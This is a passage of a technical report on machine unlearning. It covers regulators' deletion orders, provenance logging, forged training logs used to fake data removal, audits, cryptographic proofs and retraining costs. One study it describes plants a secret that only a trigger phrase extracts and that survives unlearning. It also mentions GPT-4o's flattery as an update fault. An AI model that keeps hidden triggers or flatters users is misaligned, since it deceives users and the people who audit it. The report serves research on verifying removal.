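The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and ordered such deletions. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, covered algorithms derived even partly from that data. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models developed with data that a diet app had collected from children without parental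 consent.

The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, also applied to data held outside the company. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders are a loose precedent for tracing derivatives. Most were settlements, and each binds only the company concerned. They also required companies to delete whole models, which is much simpler than removing one update and keeping the rest. Wording such as "in whole or in part", if applied literally to twenty sequential updates, would cover every version from the seventh onwards. An operator with a good dependency graph could at least argue for a narrower remedy by showing which modules had never used the data. It is less clear whether a learning rate chosen using that data would count as derived from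 it.

### What provenance tools record

Software for tracing files and training runs already exists. DVC, an open-source tool, stores fingerprints of the input and output files of each step in a training pipeline. When a file changes, DVC reruns only the steps that depend on it, which is how an operator would redo a closure. MLflow, also open-source, records the settings and results of training runs. On Hugging Face, developers can name the model they built theirs from, and the site displays the resulting family tree.

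These tools record only the information they are given. DVC won't show that an engineer picked a learning rate after seeing the seventh update's test scores, unless the comparison was a step in the pipeline. Hugging Face's family trees depend on developers declaring the parent model. Neither tool covers users' reactions, which are usually stored in a product's own logs.

Ai2's OLMoTrace takes an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models and searches the training data for passages that match it word for word. The search can reveal a forgotten copy of a document, but it misses paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the passage caused the answer. It also requires access to the full training data, which few companies give outsiders.

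For the twenty updates, the most valuable records are probably the model version attached to each answer and rating, and a list of the data and models used in each update. Both are easy to save at the time but almost impossible to reconstruct a year later.

### Keeping records of data that must be erased

Tracing deleted data requires keeping some information about it, which the person who withdrew the data may also want erased. Even a fingerprint (a hash of the record) can reveal the record. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion fingerprints a second could match a fingerprint to its number within ten seconds. Computing the fingerprints with a secret key prevents this, as long as the operator keeps the key safe.

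Chourasia and Shah prove that the computations an operator stores to speed up later deletions can leak a deleted record, even if each published model meets the removal guarantee. Every new model reveals a little more about these computations, and after enough releases an observer can identify the deleted record. A log that training never reads cannot leak in this way, although a thief or an employee could still read it.

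If the operator erases everything, including the fingerprint of a deleted document, the next crawl of the web may bring the document back. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims that allow some retention, but they do not obviously justify keeping a permanent list of everyone who asked to be forgotten.

Most of the dependency graph needs no personal data. For example, an entry stating that update 12 used answers from a certain model version does not identify anyone. The operator needs personal identifiers mainly to find the updates where a person's data entered. Once those updates and all the updates that depend on them have been redone, the operator can delete the identifiers and keep only keyed fingerprints to stop the same data from being added again.

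## Whether anyone can check that an update has been removed

An operator can use a dependency graph to find which modules to repair, but the person who withdrew the data usually has only the operator's word that the repairs took place. The operator might be tempted to skip them, because retraining takes computation and the withdrawn data may have improved the model. Inspecting the new weights doesn't show whether the repairs were made, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given record.

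### The same weights from different data

When a program averages the gradients in each batch, different batches can produce the same step. In the one-weight model, a batch with a = 6 and a = 8 moves the weight from 0 to 3.5, just as the earlier batch with a = 4 and a = 10 did. So nobody can tell from the weight which batch the operator trained on.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how an operator could exploit this to fake a removal. It starts from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues had designed as evidence that someone did the work of training a model. The trainer keeps a log of the checkpoints, batches and settings. To check a step, a verifier loads the checkpoint before it, repeats the step with the logged batch and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The step passes if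 the distance is below a threshold, which allows for rounding differences between computers.

Checking a training log works fairly well against a thief who has only the final weights and would have to invent the whole log. An operator who wants to fake a removal already has a genuine log, and has to alter only the steps whose batches contained the record. For each of these steps, the operator finds a batch without the record that gives nearly the same gradient, and lists that batch instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If the altered log passes the check, the operator appears to have removed the record, although the model hasn't changed.

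Large batches make forging easier because the average gradients of large random batches resemble one another. Making batches 100 times as large typically makes their averages differ by a tenth as much. Thudi and colleagues prove that an operator who can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples from the same source can eventually get the distance below any threshold above zero. Because real operators have limited data, Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, drawing random batches and keeping the closest one. The distances were below 0.0001, and about 0.000001 with batches of 1,000 examples.

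### Whether a forged log would pass

Those distances need to be compared with how much honest re-runs differ, which Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. For a digit network of the same type, honest re-runs differed by about 0.00000001 on the same GPU and by about ten times as much on a different one. The best forgeries in the earlier study were therefore about 100 times further off than an honest re-run on the same GPU. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the honest error in the two more precise number formats.

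Forging came much closer to succeeding in bfloat16, a less precise format that speeds up training but increases the numerical error that occurs even without forgery. When the forger replaced one example in 100, the forgery's error was either similar to this ordinary error or about ten times as large. Companies often train large models in low precision and with large batches, so these results are less reassuring for large models than for small networks.

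A verifier can avoid choosing a threshold by requiring an exact match. Suliman and colleagues got identical results when they repeated deterministic training on the same GPU with the same software. They also cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match. But on a different GPU, honest deterministic runs differed by about 0.000001, as much as the best forgeries did. A strict verifier therefore needs the same type of GPU as the operator, or training software that gives identical results on different chips.

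Because different data can produce the same weights, Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can make an auditable claim only about the procedure. The operator has to show that it ran a particular removal algorithm and let outsiders check this. The same applies to certified removal, because a proven bound gives little assurance unless someone can confirm that the operator ran the algorithm described in the proof.

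### Testing the model's behaviour

The weakest evidence is also the easiest to get, because anyone who can query a model can test it for traces of the removed data. Membership inference scores each record by how strongly the model's outputs suggest it was trained on that record. Researchers often report the probability that a removed record scores higher than one the model never saw. A value of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two groups, and many people read it as a sign of forgetting.

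That reading can be wrong, as Gulati and Wunder (2026) found in *Deletion You Can Check*. They fine-tuned each of two small language models on 1,000 documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them, so the test should have given about 0.5 for the repeated run. On a collection of books, it gave 0.257 for one model and 0.122 for the other. The models' original training had probably included the removed books but not the comparison books, so the two groups differed before any fine-tuning. When the researchers took comparison books from the same group as the removed ones, the first model's result rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

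A badly damaged model can also score 0.5, because it does equally poorly on everything. Gulati and Wunder therefore add conditions. The loss on the removed documents must rise at least half as much as it does with retraining, the loss on the other documents must change by no more than a fifth of that amount, and the model must remain about as good at predicting other text. They judged approximate methods by all these conditions on only one combination of model and data, and none of the settings they tested for three methods passed. Such an audit requires a retrained model for comparison, which the operator could release instead. Gulati and Wunder reply that an evaluator needs to retrain only for a few sample removals, to make sure the test works.

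*Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) applied both kinds of check to a SISA system trained on 2,000 programs. After deletions in a single shard, the system's decisions stayed close to those of a fully retrained model, and most membership scores were close to 0.5. The researchers were auditing their own system, so the study doesn't show how well the checks would catch a dishonest operator.

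Behavioural tests are better at disproving a claim than at proving one. Suppose an attack flags 60% of the removed records but only 5% of records the model never saw, a ratio of 12. Ignoring δ and sampling error, a certificate with ε = 1 allows a ratio of at most 2.7, so the certificate must be false, and the true ε is at least ln 12, or about 2.5. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) computed lower bounds of this kind in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* and found very small ones for methods with proven guarantees and large ones for several methods without. However, a small lower bound may only mean that the attack was weak.

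Tests also miss information that can be extracted only by methods they don't include. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted two secrets in a model's training data, one of which could be extracted only with a special phrase. They then ran an unlearning method until both secrets counted as forgotten on a standard test. On one model, the success rate for extracting the ordinary secret fell from 92% to 2%, but the special phrase still produced the other secret every time. The Microsoft and University of Massachusetts study found a similar gap between benchmark scores and recovery rates.

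Another weakness of testing a model's outputs is that the operator supplies them. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a dishonest operator can pass such tests without changing the model's internal representations. The paper proposes comparing the hidden states of the old and new models on the removed examples and on similar examples that stayed. This test made the right decision in 95% to 99% of cases on average, but the auditor must be able to run both models and see their intermediate results. The test also detects only that something specific to the removed examples has changed, and an approximate method could cause such a change without producing a model close to the counterfactual one.

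### Markers in the data

A data owner can prepare a more sensitive test before handing over the data. Sommer and colleagues developed one called Athena, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. The owner adds a marker to some examples and gives those examples a wrong label. A model trained on them learns to give that label to any input with the marker. After requesting removal, the owner queries the model with marked examples to check whether it still gives the wrong label.

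The test can give strong statistical evidence. Suppose a model that learned the marker gives the wrong label 90% of the time, while other models give it 10% of the time by chance. The owner tries 20 marked examples and concludes that the data are still there if the wrong label appears at least ten times. If the trials are independent, the chance of a mistaken conclusion is below 1 in 100,000, whether or not the data were removed.

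The owner needs only ordinary query access, but has to mark the data before training. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this as a limitation, and adds that most verification methods cover only a small set of examples chosen in advance. Marking the data also means deliberately teaching the model mistakes, which few operators would accept from thousands of contributors. Markers also can't prove that the rest of the data has been removed. Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest operator can pass marker tests while preserving information from the removed data. Markers are therefore most useful for catching an operator who has done nothing, which may be enough for a supplier whose collection makes up the entire seventh update.

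### Re-running one shard

Training logs are stronger evidence if the operator cannot rewrite them later. After each update, the operator can publish a hash of the log, with a secret random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. Any later change to the log would change the hash, so the operator could not forge the old log after a removal request arrives.

An auditor still has to check the training steps, and a small random sample may not be enough. Suppose a record appeared once in each of ten passes, so that ten of 10,000 steps used it. If the auditor repeats 100 steps at random, the chance of including one of those ten is about 10%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat about 2,600 steps.

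With sharding, the auditor can repeat all the relevant training. If there are 20 shards of equal size, re-running one takes about 5% of the original computation. Abdullah X's bit-exact replays show that such a check can work on a single GPU with fixed software. For auditors with different hardware, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a way to keep the two runs consistent. In one comparison, training took 11 seconds and the audit 13.5 seconds. The auditor has to see the training data and the weights, so anyone the operator doesn't trust with both has to rely on the auditor instead of checking directly.

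Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest operator can actually retrain without the removed data and still preserve some of its influence by choosing the batches. To prevent this, *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring the operator to form the batches from random numbers that nobody can manipulate and anyone can verify. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, an operator could otherwise choose from about 3 × 10²³ possible batches. The verified random numbers would instead determine all 103 batches in each pass.

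Random batches do not help if the remaining data contain a near-copy of the removed record, because the near-copy produces almost the same gradient. Wang and colleagues suggest flagging such examples during retraining. They do not settle what to do with a flagged example, which may belong to someone who never asked for its removal.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

An operator that wants to prove, without showing anyone the data, that it retrained a shard could use trusted hardware. Weng and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, use a protected area of an Intel processor. The processor can sign a statement about which program it ran, and outsiders can check the signature. They have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection.

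Cryptographic proofs don't require a trusted chip. The operator rewrites the training program as a very large set of equations, then produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the calculation was correct.

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed such proofs for a model that keeps changing. The operator proves each training update and each removal, and maintains a growing list of hashes of removed records. For every later update, the operator must also prove that none of the new records' hashes are on this list. The operator could still add the same data under a new identifier, a problem the researchers leave open.

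The proof shows only that the operator ran the agreed procedure, which may be a poor one. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on linear regression with 100 examples, ten of which the operator had to remove. Proving that the operator had retrained took 4 minutes 58 seconds. Proving amnesiac unlearning, the subtraction method that gave the wrong answer in the one-weight example, took 2 minutes 18 seconds. Both proofs were valid, but only retraining removes the examples exactly.

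Later systems handle much larger models. *zkDL* (2023) proved one training step for a network with 10 million weights in less than a second. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove the training of adapters on language models.

| System | Model | What the operator proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Linear regression | Retraining on the remaining 90 examples | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
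| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Network with 4 hidden neurons | Training on 100 examples | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
| Wang and colleagues | Network with 4 hidden neurons | One step on 50 examples | 0.94 s | 0.2 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | One adapter step on one example | 278 to 803 s | Under 4 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter of rank 8 | One step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s | 0.008 s |

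The times come from different computers and proof systems, so they give only a rough idea of progress. The figures for VeriLoRA include the time to create cryptographic commitments, which are sealed records of the intermediate results. At these rates, proving 1,000 single-example steps would take about three days for the smallest model and nine for the largest. That might be acceptable for one small module, but not for an expert trained on 50 billion tokens. Sharding also reduces the proving time, because the operator has to prove only the retraining of the affected shard, as Wang and colleagues note.

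Sometimes the operator needs the proof, because customers have personalised copies of a model on their own devices and the operator cannot remove anything from those copies itself. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), the operator publishes a removal step, and each device proves that it applied the step to its own copy of a vision model. The step is approximate, so the proofs show that every device applied it but not that the removal was complete.

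### What a comparison can give away

Most of these checks work better with access to the model before and after the removal. The same access can expose the removed data, even when the removal is exact. If the average of two numbers is 7 and becomes 10 after one is removed, the removed number must have been 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. Bertran and colleagues showed in 2024 that a similar comparison can recover a deleted record almost exactly from a linear regression model.

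Neural networks reveal less, but they often reveal enough to show whose data the operator removed. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 by comparing a classifier's output probabilities before and after a removal. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) sorted examples into removed, kept and never seen. With SISA as the removal method, their method was right 95.6% of the time on one set of photographs, compared with 33% for guessing. It also worked on a language model.

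People who leave their data in can be affected too. On the same photographs, an older attack recognised 72% of the kept examples before a removal and 83% after it, even though the operator had fully retrained the model. Fu and colleagues tested several defences, all of which reduced accuracy somewhat.

Keeping old versions, whether for rollback or for customers who have pinned them, can conflict with removing data for privacy. Anyone with access to the versions from before and after a removal can compare them, which may reveal something about the removed data. The comparison is especially clean with removable modules, because the two versions differ only by the detached module. An operator who removes data for privacy should therefore stop serving the old version at the same time. Restoring a checkpoint from before the removal would also bring the data back, so the operator would have to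 delete the affected checkpoints or rebuild them without the data, as SISA does with its saved states.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that any signal clear enough to let a user confirm removal may also reveal that the data were in the training set. Restricting access can partly resolve this conflict. The paper proposes a strong signal for auditors with internal access, which the operator suppresses in the public model's answers. Users would then have to trust the auditor. If an update was faulty but contained nothing private, the operator can safely keep both versions available, which makes the removal easier to check.

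### Certifying that nothing else changed

Some customers care less about which data went into a model than about whether an update had side effects. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a way to check for these. Before training, the developer writes a "declared change envelope", which specifies the inputs on which the update may change the model's decisions, such as medical questions, and publishes a hash of it. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on real requests and measures how often their decisions differ outside the envelope. This rate, called the update's leakage, can be measured without knowing the right answers.

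In a simple version of the test, if the two models agree on 59 random requests outside the envelope, the developer can be 95% confident that the leakage is below 5%, because a leakage rate of 5% would produce 59 agreements in a row less than 5% of the time. Usama and Qadir use a stricter test that stays valid no matter how often the developer looks at the results or when the developer stops testing. With that test, well-contained updates needed a few hundred to a few thousand requests to pass at 5%.

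In ordinary updates, where the researchers trained adapters for a particular subject or policy, only 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were inside the envelope. One medical update raised accuracy outside its envelope by 1.1 points while changing 9.9% of the decisions there, so a test of overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Leakage fell three- to sevenfold when the researchers also trained the adapters to reproduce the old model's decisions on other prompts, and these updates could pass on multiple-choice questions. No update passed in open-ended chat, where just processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unchanged model's answers.

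The test compares two models' decisions regardless of their training data, so it does not certify removal. An update trained on stolen medical records could pass if it changed only medical answers. A correct removal could also fail, because the counterfactual model may differ from the current one on any subject. The test is more useful for withdrawing a faulty update. An operator could announce that detaching the seventh module will affect only answers about tax, and then certify that decisions on other subjects have hardly changed.

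### An audit of one module

Suppose the seventh update is a module on a frozen base. Its supplier withdraws 500 of its 5,000 documents, and the operator retrains the module on the other 4,500. An outside auditor could check this retraining if the operator published hashes of the base model, the training code, the settings and each module's list of documents before the original training.

1. The operator publishes a hash of the new list of documents. Only then does it draw random numbers from a public source, which determine the order of the data and every other random choice.
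2. The operator retrains the module and publishes a hash of the result.
3. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor receives the documents and both lists and checks them against the hashes. The new list must be the old one without the 500 documents. The auditor also searches the remaining documents for copies and close paraphrases.
4. The auditor retrains the module from the frozen base with deterministic settings, on the same type of GPU, and compares the hash of the result with the published one. If the operator had secretly trained on anything else, the hashes would almost certainly differ. A mismatch could also come from a faulty chip, so the auditor should find the first step that differs before accusing anyone.
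5. The auditor sends unannounced questions to the public service and compares the answers with those of a private copy that contains the new module. Because batching can change answers, the auditor first measures how often the private copy disagrees with itself. A clearly higher rate of disagreement suggests that the operator is serving a different model.

The fourth step takes about an hour for a module that took an hour to train. If the supplier withdraws all 5,000 documents, the operator detaches the module and has nothing to retrain. The auditor instead confirms that the other nineteen modules match hashes published before the request, and re-runs some of them to check that they used only their listed data. If one of the nineteen had secretly been trained on the withdrawn documents, re-running one at random would find it only about 5% of the time, so the auditor should start with the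 modules that the dependency graph links to the seventh module.

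## What reversible updates would cost

Auditing one module takes about as much computation as training it. How much that is, and how it compares with redoing a series of updates, depends on the size of the model and the updates. The figures below are illustrative and assume a model with 70 billion weights that receives twenty updates of 1 billion tokens each.

### Computation for one removal

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradient. One update therefore takes 6 × 70 billion weights × 1 billion tokens, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100, a widely rented NVIDIA GPU, does about 400 trillion useful operations a second if training runs at 40% of the chip's peak speed, so an update takes about 290 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction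 price of $2.74 an hour for mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, one update costs about $800.

Withdrawing the seventh of 20 sequential updates means redoing the 13 after it, which takes 5.5 × 10²¹ operations and costs about $10,400. For an update chosen at random, the operator redoes 9.5 on average, for $7,600. If the updates are independent modules, detaching one requires no retraining.

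Removing only some of an update's data takes more work than withdrawing all of it, because the operator also has to repeat the update without the unwanted items. The work increases when those items are scattered across updates. Ten items spread at random over the twenty updates affect about eight of them, and sixty affect about nineteen. If the updates were trained in sequence, the operator has to redo the earliest affected update and every update after it. With ten items, the earliest is usually one of the first few.

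| Data removed | Updates redone in a sequence | Modules retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All of update 7 | 13 ($10,400) | 0 |
| One item in update 7 | 14 ($11,200) | 1 ($800) |
| 10 scattered items | 18.6 ($14,900) | 8 ($6,400) |
| 60 scattered items | 20 ($15,900) | 19 ($15,200) |

The computation estimates for modules are slightly too high. Training an adapter takes about a third less computation than training the whole model, because it doesn't require computing gradients for the frozen weights.

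These are small sums for a company that can afford to serve such a model. They grow in proportion to both the model's size and the amount of data, so with ten times as many weights and tokens, withdrawing the seventh update would cost about $1 million. Reinforcement learning adds to the cost because the model has to write the answers it learns from. Rental prices also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At $1.70, redoing the thirteen updates would have cost about $6,400.

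Approximate unlearning, which may leave a small trace of the data, would save the operator only $8,800 compared with exact unlearning. It might take one pass over the seventh update's data and one over an equal amount of retained data, which would cost about $1,600, but it would come with no guarantee. The cost of adding a certificate can't be estimated, since nobody has a useful one for all the weights of a model this size. Giving up the guarantee for this saving seems unwise if somebody has a claim to the data, though it may be reasonable for a much larger model.

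Replaying a recorded run takes the same thirteen updates, but the operator also has to pay to make the original training deterministic. Training all twenty updates normally costs $16,000. The 12% to 60% slowdown measured for CertiSum would add between $1,900 and $9,600, and OPEN-1B's much slower software would add at least $67,000. The operator pays this extra amount even if nobody asks for a removal. Ordinary retraining from the sixth checkpoint is already exact, so determinism mainly lets the operator check the result.

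### Storage and the cost of each answer

A full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight the running model uses, 4 for a more precise copy that training adjusts, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. One checkpoint of the whole model therefore takes 980 GB, and twenty take about 20 TB. (Abdullah X's starting checkpoints took only about 4 bytes per weight, probably because the optimizer had no averages to save yet.) An adapter with 0.5% as many weights as the model takes 0.7 GB, so twenty adapters take 14 GB.

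In mid-2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* listed standard storage at about 2 cents per gigabyte a month and archive storage at about 0.12 cents. Keeping twenty full checkpoints would cost $365 a month in standard storage and $22 in archive storage. Reading one checkpoint back from the archive would cost about $46. Google also charges for a full year of archive storage if a customer deletes the file sooner, as an operator might have to after a privacy request.

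At these prices, keeping checkpoints saves money even if the operator expects only one removal in 25 years. Without them, the operator would have to restart from the base model and redo all nineteen remaining updates, instead of 9.5 on average. Checkpoints therefore save $7,600 per removal, while archiving them costs about $260 a year.

The conclusion holds even with frequent releases. An operator who released a model of this size every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, would have about 1,750 checkpoints after a year. They would take up 1.7 petabytes and cost $32,000 a month in standard storage, or $1,900 a month in archive storage.

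The cost of producing answers matters much more. At 2 bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two H100s with 80 GB of memory each. Renting them costs $4,000 a month. If the operator trains a whole model on each update and combines the models' votes, as in SISA, the service needs forty GPUs and costs $80,000 a month. The extra $76,000 would pay for ten average removals from a single sequence every month. A busier service needs more copies of every model, so the gap grows with traffic.

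Adapters avoid nearly all of this extra computation. A router that picks one adapter per question adds about 0.5%, and running all twenty at once adds about 10%. Larger modules fall in between. FlexOlmo with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model.

### How little an operator can store

Methods that make removal fast usually do so by storing more. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* that these methods keep checkpoints, many models, detailed statistics about training or at least all the remaining data. Several groups have since proved how much of this storage is unavoidable, though only for models much simpler than neural networks.

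Suppose a bank's model flags every payment at or above the smallest fraudulent one in its training data. The trained model is a single number, the amount of that payment. If the bank has to remove the payment from the training data, the new threshold should be the next smallest fraudulent amount, which the model doesn't store. To handle the removal of any 100 payments, the bank would have to keep the 101 smallest fraudulent amounts.

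Radić and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that see only the model and the data to be forgotten. In their threshold problem, with 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible values, ordinary training keeps about 10 bits of information about the data, while supporting 100 removals takes on the order of 1,000. For support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, they show that no such method can offer a fixed bound for all datasets and remain useful, even for a single removal.

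The problem remains even if the operator can keep separate records. *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies the simpler task of deciding whether any rule of a given kind fits all the remaining labels. Suppose the rule is a single cut-off, with values below it labelled "no" and values above it labelled "yes". If data are only ever added, it is enough to store two examples, the largest "no" and the smallest "yes". Once people can withdraw any number of examples, the storage has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

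Capping the number of deletions reduces the storage needed, but the savings shrink quickly as the cap rises. Suppose the examples have 100 features and the rule is a flat boundary between two classes. If no boundary fits all the data, then none fits some group of at most 102 examples, and a single deletion can fix this only by removing one of that group. The operator therefore needs to store about 100 examples to handle one deletion. By the same argument, two deletions require about 10,000 examples and three require about a million. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, so for more than a few deletions it is simpler to store the whole dataset.

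*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) reports a proof that exact unlearning for linear classification requires storing the entire dataset. The paper avoids this requirement by weakening the definition of unlearning. The new definition considers an attacker who sees everything the system still stores after a removal, so a system that stores less data exposes less information to the attacker. The paper's algorithm trains on a small selection of the examples and needs to store only those.

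Ghazi and colleagues instead move the storage to the people who supplied the data. Suppose eight people each give a number, and the model is the smallest of the eight. The fifth person receives a ticket containing the smallest number from people 1 to 4, the smallest from people 7 and 8, and person 6's number. To withdraw, the fifth person hands in the ticket, and the smallest of its three entries becomes the new model. The operator stores only the model. With a million people, each ticket needs only about twenty entries. The method requires summaries that the operator can merge exactly, as with minimums, and nobody knows how to summarize a neural network's training data that way.

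These lower bounds make little financial difference to the operator of the twenty updates. The updates' 20 billion tokens take up about 80 GB, which costs $1.50 a month to store. The greater burden is having to keep the data at all. An operator who deletes training data after use, perhaps to protect the people in it, may later be unable to remove one person's influence exactly.

The proofs also allow requests to delete any examples, or any up to a limit. An operator who only withdraws whole updates has a much easier task. Twenty independent adapters, totaling 14 GB, can produce the right model for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of updates, without any training data.

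### Delay

On 64 GPUs, redoing thirteen updates takes about 59 hours, if the operator can get the GPUs. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers were not giving up the capacity they had. Reserving 64 H100s for a year in case of a removal would cost $1.3 million at the March contract price, over a hundred times the cost of the removal. A company that trains all the time would interrupt other work instead, which is cheaper but delays that work.

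Meanwhile the operator must either serve the model with the unwanted update or roll back to the sixth checkpoint, which temporarily loses thirteen good updates. Detaching a module takes seconds. If only part of the module's data has to be removed, the operator can leave the module off for about five hours while 64 GPUs retrain it, and customers lose one update rather than fourteen.

### Testing the model again

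Any change to the weights can invalidate earlier tests. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, say this limits updates to a deployed model more than GPU time does. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, customers' own tests and sometimes outside approval. All of these refer to one exact file. Fine-tuning produces a different file, so the operator has to repeat the tests.

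The method keeps the released model's file fixed. To save memory, many released models store each weight as one of sixteen values, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. Suppose three neighbouring values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so training can move the weight within that interval without changing the stored value. If an update moves it to 0.23, the operator stores the extra 0.03 in a separate file and recovers the released model by dropping the 0.03.

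Liu and colleagues wrote six tasks in a row into a published model with 8 billion weights. After each task, rounding recovered the correct stored value for all 6.9 billion weights that the method covers. But the model answers questions with the small changes included, and they say that its behaviour differs and that the old validation does not carry over to it. In one six-task run, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, fell by 13.7 points even though every weight stayed within a tight limit. The first task accounted for 8.2 of those points.

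The fixed file still lets an operator drop all the changes and return to a model that doesn't need retesting, because its earlier tests remain valid. But removing one update from the middle by subtracting its share would fail, as it did in the one-weight example.

The cells also fill up. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues estimate that they would hold only about two to three times as much as the first task in total, so twenty updates would not fit. They make new room by rounding the changed weights into a new release, which they call a major version. In five such events, this lowered the average score on four tests by 0.8 points. After the rounding, the operator can no longer drop the earlier updates without going back to the previous release.

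Testing can easily cost more than retraining. If ten people spent two weeks testing the model after a removal, at $100 an hour each, the testing would cost $80,000, nearly eight times as much as redoing thirteen updates. A method that halved the retraining computation would then reduce the total cost by about 6%.

Modules with a router are easier to retest after a removal. Detaching module 7 doesn't change the answer to a question that never reached it, so testers can concentrate on the questions that did. With twenty modules, the operator can also test every version with one module missing before anyone asks for a removal. There are 190 versions with two missing, so testing in advance works best for automated tests. Redoing thirteen sequential updates changes the weights throughout the model, so a careful operator would have to test everything again.

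### Lost accuracy and lost transfer

Separate modules can't build on one another, and this loss of transfer continues even if no one withdraws an update. FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points below the best jointly trained model, though that model used twice the computation. For BAR, the gap was 1.4 points. If a point of accuracy is worth more than $10,000 a year to the operator, which seems likely for a popular service, either loss would cost more than occasionally removing an update from a sequence.

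But applying updates in sequence causes its own losses. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model retained only 19.3% of the first task after five later updates. Repeating a sample of the earlier tasks' material during each update raised this to 84.8%, but did not restore the model's ability to learn. In one of the runs with an 8-billion-weight model, the score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the sixth.

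Repeating old material in later updates keeps the model from forgetting it, but also makes removal harder. If updates eight to twenty each included samples from the seventh, the operator has to find those samples and leave them out when redoing the later updates. Training separate modules on a frozen base avoids this forgetting, so the operator has less reason to mix the data.

### Matching the design to the removals

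When removals are rare, few alternatives are better than a single sequence of updates with archived checkpoints. It adds nothing to the cost of each answer, and a year with one average removal costs about $7,600 in computation. Removing a recent update costs less, because few later ones have to be redone. Faults that users notice quickly, like GPT-4o's flattery, mostly come from recent updates.

Adapters work best when whole updates are withdrawn often. At ten withdrawals a month, a sequence would need $76,000 of retraining, and the model would be out of date or under test most of the time. Withdrawing an adapter requires no retraining, however old the update is. At that rate, a separate whole model for each update costs as much in extra GPUs as it saves, so it makes sense only if adapters can't learn the task.

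For scattered items, the timing of removals can matter more than the design. Suppose sixty requests arrive over a month, each for one item in a random update. If the operator acts on each request immediately, a sequence costs $500,000 because about 630 updates must be redone, while modules cost $48,000 for sixty retrainings. If the operator waits until the end of the month, the sequence costs $15,900 and the modules $15,200. Modules therefore save a great deal if the law or a contract requires quick removal, but almost nothing if the requests can wait.

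| Pattern of removals | Cheapest design in this example |
|---|---|
| Rare and recent | Sequence with checkpoints |
| Rare and old | Sequence, unless full retesting is expensive |
| Frequent, whole updates | Routed adapters |
| Frequent, scattered, urgent | Adapters, in small modules |
| Frequent, scattered, able to wait | Either, with requests handled together |

An operator who expects most faults to appear early could combine the two designs, keeping the newest updates as adapters and merging them into the model once they have run for some months without trouble. Withdrawing an update after merging it would require going back to a checkpoint, but this should rarely be necessary.

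None of these designs makes it cheap to remove data from the base model. If the base was trained on 15 trillion tokens, retraining it would take as much computation as 15,000 updates and cost about $12 million. Retraining all twenty modules on the new base would add at most $16,000.
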